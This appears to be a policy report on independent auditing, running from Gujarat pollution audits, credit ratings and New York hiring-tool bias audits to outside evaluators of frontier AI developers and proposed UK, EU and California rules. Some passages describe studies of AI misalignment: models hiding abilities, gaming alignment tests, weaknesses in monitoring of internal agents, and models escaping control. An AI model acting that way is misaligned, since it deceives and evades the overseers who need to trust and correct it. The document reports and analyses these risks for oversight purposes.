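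After the financial crisis, Congress tried to reverse course with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required every federal agency to find the references to credit ratings in its rules and replace them within a year. The regulators missed the deadline, and by the end of 2016 they had put only a minority of the Act's requirements on ratings into effect.

This was difficult partly because regulators had never built the ability to assess credit risk themselves. The Federal Reserve said supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual investments across hundreds of institutions. Regulators replaced some of the references by letting banks use their own internal ratings, so the companies that the rules were meant to restrain judged their own risk. Regulators could have dropped risk from the rules altogether, but earlier rules that treated all loans of one kind alike had encouraged banks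 to choose the riskier ones.

Removing the references would have done little to reduce the agencies' power. Investors had grown used to ratings, and each kept using them because the others did. In Kruck's illustration, if regulators give an agency ten units of power and it uses them to gain a hundred more over 25 years, taking back the original ten will hardly hurt it. Moody's revenue from ratings and risk advice nearly doubled between 2008 and 2015. Stricter supervision may even have helped the agencies by leading investors to believe that ratings were now safe to trust.

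Kruck argues that an intermediary becomes harder to remove the stronger it was at the start, the more authority it receives and the longer regulators rely on it. This creates a dilemma for AI policy, because governments would most like to use the auditors with scarce expertise. A government that wrote one or two of them into its rules might be unable to replace them ten years later, even after a serious failure. It could reduce this risk by keeping some testing staff of its own, as the UK does at AISI.

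### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires audits of some AI tools. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

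The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups by sex and race:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply with it by publishing the figure, though the employer might still be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

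Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public list kept by the city, employers put the reports in different places, and some replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. (Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but the team published its data and code for others to check.)

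The audits did reveal something. Just over half, 53%, reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But many gave a reader little idea of how a particular employer's tool treated applicants:

- An employer could rely on an audit that pooled data from several companies using the same tool, even if little or none of the data was its own.
- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.
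- For tools that score applicants, auditors calculated how many people in each group scored above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, so a tool could look fair at the median and still reject far more women at the score an employer actually used.
- In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose 50 more women applied in the example above but did not state their sex. If the tool rejected all 50, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%. If it passed all 50, it would have selected 90 of 150, or 60%. With men still at 50%, the impact ratio for women could range from about 0.53 to 1. At the top of that range, women would be selected more often than men, and the ratio for men would fall to about 0.83.

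Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In 70% of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. This test is deliberately extreme because it assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the team assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

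Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made confident claims. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers could not find a published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The incentive formula would predict this pattern, since companies had chosen the auditor and could decide what to publish beyond the required summary, but the pattern does not prove that the auditor was dishonest.

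### When employers decide whether the law applies

Most large employers seem to have published no audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of them used software to track job applications. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some of that software only stores applications and some companies may not have used it to hire in New York.

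The law also lets many employers avoid it, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this definition under the city's rules only when an employer relies entirely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters consider the score alongside a CV and an interview, conclude that the law does not apply, and publish nothing, without having to explain its reasoning to the city.

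An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company has no hiring tool, has one that falls outside the law's definition, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues, whose research Gerchick's team summarises, call this "null compliance". They found only 13 different audit reports, and 96% of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools are fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law did not cover them.

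Groves and colleagues, in another study that Gerchick's team cites, describe how industry lobbying helped shape the definition while the city was writing its rules. A narrow definition can be reasonable, since a city doesn't need to audit every spreadsheet in a personnel office. But an employer that decides it is exempt should at least have to record its reasons and show them to the regulator on request. The city could then check samples of both exemptions and audits.

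### One problem found, at least 17 missed

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the city's reviews were superficial.

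The department had written an enforcement workbook but did not use it for these reviews, and it did not consult the city's own technology office. It also relied on complaints to find offenders, although a rejected applicant rarely knows what a hiring tool did. Even people who tried to complain might not have got through, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

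Weak enforcement affects an employer's calculation much as it affects an auditor's. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day. At that rate, an employer caught after 100 days without an audit would owe $150,000 for a single daily violation. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that thought only about money would buy one if it saw more than about a 13% chance of being caught. With so few reviews and so many lost complaints, it could reasonably have guessed the chance was much lower.

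The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The city also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports. The law gives a rejected applicant a clearer legal claim, but she may still struggle to find out that the tool treated her unfairly.

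### What makes an audit informative

Among these cases, auditors became clearly more honest only under Gujarat's reformed system. It differed from the others in who chose and paid the auditors, and in how often someone repeated their work. It also had a measurable standard and an enforcer willing to act on bad results.

| | Who selects and pays | Re-checking | Standard | Action on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
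| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Very little | Numerical pollution limits | The board largely ignored the audits |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers select at random and a central fund pays | A random 20% of readings | The same limits | Severe penalties, mainly for the dirtiest factories |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Usually the borrower | Regulators lacked the capacity | A grade for the risk of default | Financial rules applied the grade automatically |
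| Local Law 144 | The employer or the software vendor | The city reviewed 32 companies superficially | A ratio with no minimum | No known enforcement by early 2025 |

Both systems in Gujarat used the same pollution limits, so a measurable standard was not enough to keep auditors honest. But the standard made the re-checks possible, because it gave the colleges a number to compare. New York also had a number, but auditors could calculate it from pooled or invented data, and no result required an employer to act.

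Acting on audit results can backfire when the auditor is not independent, as credit ratings show. The more a rating affected a borrower's costs, the more the borrower gained from a lenient agency. If a government made market access depend on an AI audit, auditors would face the same pressure to be lenient, so the government should decide who selects and pays them before it attaches serious consequences to their reports.

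The UK could already apply much of this to a bank. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can order an expert review of a firm and appoint the expert itself, although the firm pays. For the AI loan summaries, the FCA could choose the expert, fix the fee in advance and ask for 1,500 summaries to be compared with the original documents. It could set a limit of, say, one serious omission per 500 summaries, and have a second expert recheck a random 300. If the tool failed, the FCA could stop the bank from using it. The experts would know how often the summaries went wrong, but they would have no right to examine the underlying model unless its developer agreed.

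## How outside auditors examine frontier AI developers

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had by October 2026 signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not specify how much an auditor may see or what happens if the auditor finds a problem.

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would gain from a larger market for audits, but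 they also know better than most people what companies withhold.

### From a claim to a published report

An audit needs claims that someone can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to support its overall judgement about misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An auditor can ask what evidence supports each claim and whether the overall judgement would still hold if one were wrong.

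Most outside assessments have relied on public information and on products anyone can use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the insides of models, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and to be able to interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to certain members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also use AI to summarise documents too sensitive to hand over.

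Next, the auditor compares its findings with a standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the company's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of repeating the company's preferred tests. A company's policy is the weakest of these standards because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and the one in August. The changes may have been improvements, but an auditor who checks a company only against its current policy cannot tell whether it met its earlier commitments.

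The auditor's report should give the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and say how much confidence readers can have in it. The company may correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

Audit findings also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They also propose combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

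The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company because testing a single model can mislead. A model might refuse every dangerous request in testing, while the company stores the model's files so insecurely that a thief could steal them and remove the safeguards. Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, so a review of public products alone would miss some of the risk.

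### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best practice of early 2026, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's claims and a broader look at the organisation.

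AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Financial auditors rarely promise that much. An AI auditor would also have to establish that the model it tested was the one in use and that nobody had trained a more dangerous version elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues argue that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all receive more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI. The comparison is meant to show that secrecy need not prevent an audit, because companies regularly open confidential records to accountants, possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and security specialists they pay to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created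 after the Enron scandal to oversee accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.

AI auditors have no agreed standards comparable to the accounting rules for what counts as revenue. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards without trusting a private judgement.

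Even before researchers agree on such a measure, auditors can usefully check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring covers every system it should, and whether anyone acted on a warning. Cotra's objection applies most strongly to the broad conclusion that a model is safe.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour.

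The reviewers were much less impressed by the argument for the claim. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reason a risk is low matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, to be able to pursue them unnoticed and to get past the company's safeguards. If the chances are 5%, 10% and 20%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the overall risk is 0.1%. An auditor who can confirm only the second figure might be unable to rule out a 50% chance of harmful aims and an 80% chance that the safeguards fail, so the risk could be as high as 4%. If a more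 capable model raised the second figure to 60%, the upper estimate would rise to 24%, even though the company's training and safeguards were no worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

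METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. A company sets such a threshold below the point of danger to give itself time to prepare, so a late or mistaken reading leaves it less time.

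The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and listed, as far as it could, the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

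Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and readers cannot judge whether they would have agreed with METR's interpretation. Financial auditors do not publish their working papers either, but the accounting board can inspect them, while nobody has a similar right to inspect METR's.

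Criticism sometimes leads to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, then published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR included an appendix on the differences so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

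METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

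OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
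|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Block it or remove any part, though Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Remove any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as an employee would | Remove information in set categories |
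| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

In all four cases the developer decides whom to admit. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR raises money from donors, and its *Updates* (2026) reports commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that funding, it depends less on a company's goodwill than a small firm living on audit fees would. Accenture, a commercial business, presumably expects to be paid, so it has more reason to worry about the next contract. Brundage and colleagues think researchers should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

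Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

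Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic's promise not to block METR's reports and METR's record of publishing unwelcome findings address part of the criticism. The point about authority is still valid, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank and METR does not. Both companies' arrangements also include METR, so a type of fault its methods miss at one company could easily go unnoticed at the other.

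More access also makes evaluators more attractive targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An auditor that held a developer's training secrets would need security close to the developer's own, which would be expensive for a small non-profit.

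Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. If a second team repeated METR's tests and reached the same answer, readers would not have to rely so heavily on METR's judgement where its evidence is redacted.

### When a public body should do the audit

Governments could employ the evaluators directly. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for patterns in nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cyber security at nuclear plants. They divided each audit into three tasks (designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence) and recorded whether public or private bodies did each one.

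In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and overseeing auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors do the first two jobs and public bodies oversee them. Public involvement was generally greater where an industry had few companies, third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI.

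Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under their proposal, private auditors with public oversight would handle tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, as well as most reviews of company governance and security. Private firms already do similar work in other industries, and they can add staff quickly when demand rises.

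The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but they don't show which division works best, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the audits were. Following earlier research on governance, they assumed that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the risks. Their cases are all American, apart from an added European one on online platforms.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The body would also need a guaranteed right of access, which the UK's AISI lacks. They suggest funding the audits with a mix of public money and industry fees, and appointing private firms from a pool according to their expertise, so that a developer would contribute to the cost without choosing its examiner.

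Public evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. A government that hopes to attract a developer's next data centre may not welcome a damaging report about that developer. If public and private evaluators are both involved, each can notice when the other has been too lenient, but only if both see enough of the evidence.

### A market for private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would give private bodies a larger role through what they call "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose among several. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government checks whether each one delivers the required results.

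A government might limit a bank to one serious omission per 500 AI loan summaries. One private regulator could send people to compare summaries with the original files. Another might develop software that samples the bank's work every night. Both could write detailed rules, monitor the bank and penalise it for violations, whereas an ordinary auditor only monitors.

England and Wales already regulate lawyers in a similar way. The Legal Services Board, a public body, oversees several approved regulators, and some kinds of legal business can choose which of them will license them. Hadfield and Clark first published their idea for AI in December 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, later supported it. In 2024 he called for a market of companies that test AI.

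Developers could choose the most lenient regulator, just as borrowers could shop around for a generous credit rating. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this. A lenient regulator would fail to produce the required results, so the government could revoke its licence, and the companies it oversaw would have to find another regulator.

Judging private regulators by their results works better for loan summaries than for catastrophes. A government can count errors in thousands of summaries, but it may have no disasters to count even when regulation is poor. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a major accident in a year under careful regulation and a 10% chance under lax regulation. A private regulator with three clients has six chances of an accident over two years. A careful regulator would have a clean record about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and a lax one about 53% of the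 time (0.90⁶). The government often could not tell them apart by results alone. It would have to examine their methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped the private regulators would provide.

Competition may also be weak in a market with so few developers. A private regulator that earned a third of its income from one company would find it hard to penalise that company. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work across many countries, with a licence from each government. That would give them more customers in industries such as banking, but it would not increase the number of frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark also say that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

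Hadfield and Clark's proposal is partly a response to the worry that private bodies make political choices on the public's behalf. Elected governments would decide what counts as an acceptable result, and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. But some of the proposed results, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars, are vague. If the government doesn't set a specific rate, the private regulator will have to choose one.

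### California's voluntary system

California considered a version of this idea but enacted something much milder. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which creates a system of state-recognised AI auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of them.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of the California law, under which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and procedures for choosing IVOs, and for suspending or removing those that make false statements, have conflicts of interest or fail to keep proper records. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

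No developer has to use an IVO. SB 813 states that it does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California.

An IVO must not be controlled by the company it assesses or depend on that company for its operations or management. The company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The IVO may still feel pressure to keep the company as a client. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest under reforms that stopped companies from choosing their own auditors.

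The first version of SB 813 offered developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to the summaries of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the developer of a certified product would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff produced evidence to overturn that assumption.

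Supporters of such protection can argue that developers will not volunteer for demanding audits without something in return. But developers might then look for the easiest certificate that protected them in court. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the enacted law an audit performed to an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A court can therefore ask how good the audit was. American judges have often accepted employers' anti-discrimination policies without asking how good they were, so the change will matter only if courts examine the quality of audits.

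The purpose of the audits also narrowed. Under a later draft, they would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was demanding enough.

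AB 1405 regulates the auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to view the register and report misconduct through it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who expose wrongdoing. Accountants can qualify for exemption from some requirements because California's accountancy board already regulates them.

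An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client in the 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and from auditing a company if they have an interest likely to impair their judgement. An auditor could therefore ask the client for a job as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions to prevent this.

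The public may learn little from the audits. AB 1405 requires the auditor to report to the company it audited, and SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the results. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on matters such as its methods, funding and governance.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a January draft, names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. Virginia is considering the same idea through HB 797, which directs a legislative commission on technology to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to PolicyRisk. The governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting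 as an independent verification org* (2026). Although California is preparing for audits, neither bill requires a frontier developer to have one.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects audit requirements to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That looks early for California, where the deadlines for the IVO criteria and the register are in 2028 and 2029. Until a law requires audits, demand will have to come from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when buying AI, particularly for health and defence, and that insurers make clear whether their policies cover harm from AI.

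### After a bad report

An auditor mainly supplies the check, one of the four parts of an obligation. It may help write the standard, but a law, a contract or the developer's own promise has to establish who must meet it. The auditor's strongest sanction is usually publicity.

Publicity and private criticism can work when the problem is fixable and the company wants to fix it. In 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they found several weaknesses and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring an important type of training run when the testing began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* the same month that it now monitored all such runs for its most capable models.

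METR cannot stop a company from releasing a model, because that takes a legal power or a binding promise that someone else can enforce. Its reviews of Anthropic's August report appeared more than three months after the date in July to which the risk assessment applied. METR also tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If its evaluators thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could only tell the company's leaders, publish as much as their agreement allowed and refuse to work with the company again.

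A published warning could still have consequences for companies that use the model. If METR reported that a model often left important facts out of long summaries, the FCA could ask a British bank why it kept using that model for loan applications.

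## What changes when the law places duties on developers directly

METR can warn that a model leaves important facts out of summaries, and the FCA can ask a bank why it still uses the model, but neither can order the developer to fix the model. Parliament could give a public body that power. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed new laws to fill ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and EU duties on developers have been in force since 2025. Under either approach, intermediaries such as auditors, standards bodies and sector regulators would still do much of the work, but the developer could no longer decline to take part.

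### Which of the ten gaps need a new law

Intermediaries seem able to address some of the committee's gaps under current law. The table covers each one.

| Gap | Could sector regulators, associations or auditors close it without new law? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Partly | The FCA could set an error limit for banks and the Frontier Model Forum can suggest danger thresholds, but neither can decide what risks the public should accept |
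| 2. No legal right of access to models | No | AISI and auditors need the developer's consent to see an unreleased model |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Partly | METR and others do this already, at companies that invite them |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | No | A model still inside its developer has no deployer for a regulator to press |
| 5. No proof of safety before release | Partly | The MHRA can demand evidence about a medical device and a bank can ask for test results, but the developer can release the model anyway |
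| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Partly | Regulators can require reports from firms they oversee, which may know nothing of an incident at the developer |
| 7. No power to stop a dangerous model | No | A regulator can stop one bank from using a model or withdraw one device, but the model stays on sale |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No | Once a developer has published a model's files, nobody can recall every copy |
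| 9. Poor liability and redress | Partly | A strong customer can negotiate a better contract, but that gives a rejected loan applicant no claim against the developer |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Partly | Companies can promise not to retaliate, and employment law already protects some disclosures |

Intermediaries could narrow six of the gaps but could not close any. They come closest to closing the gap in independent verification, because evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company that expects a bad report, which is the company an auditor would most want to examine, can refuse to let them in.

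If Parliament required developers to run safety tests, it would also narrow gaps in whistleblower protection and auditing. British law protects a worker who reports a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, among other things. An engineer who knows that her employer skipped a safety test may struggle to say which obligation it breached, because no UK law required the test. A legal duty to test would give her a clearer case without any change to employment law. It would also give auditors a firmer standard to check against than the company's own policy.

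The power to stop a model would be of little use by itself. An official would need evidence to justify using it, which would be hard to get without a right of access or a duty to report incidents. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called for such emergency powers in September, including an AI "kill switch". In the view Kelly reports, the other half of the problem is British firms' reliance on foreign technology. A hospital that cannot work without a model will suffer when someone switches the model off, even for a good reason.

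### A duty to prevent harm, and someone to enforce it

The committee doubts that any single law would be enough and suggests combining five approaches: rules aimed at known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would change a developer's position most, because it would apply even to risks that no rule covered.

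Britain already has a law built like this. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts take this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, fills in the details through approved codes, so Parliament did not need to foresee every machine. An employer may depart from a code, but if it ends up in court it has to show that it met the duty some other way.

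Such a duty would work less well for frontier AI. Safety engineers can estimate how often an unguarded saw injures someone and compare that with the price of a guard, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. A court would therefore have little to weigh the cost of a precaution against, and would probably ask what other careful developers do. If so, the Frontier Model Forum's briefs and the auditors' standards would matter much more than they do now, and the companies that write them would help define their own legal duty.

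The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, to protect AISI's cooperation with companies and its ability to attract talent. A developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to scientists who cannot fine it. The committee also thinks that government, which answers to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable, and that researchers should inform those decisions.

Aviation separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airline. But accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, whereas AISI relies on developers' goodwill. If AISI had to pass everything it learned to the new regulator, developers would soon treat the two as one body. The regulator would have to build a second laboratory, though,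 if AISI passed on nothing. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must report, and could reasonably start with those that suggest a danger to life.

### What the EU requires of a developer

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Each developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their models pose "systemic risk" under the Act.

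The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words, or parts of words, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this tier, and the European Commission can add a smaller model that it considers as dangerous.

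A developer in the higher tier must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties do much to fill the committee's gaps on safety evidence and incident reporting.

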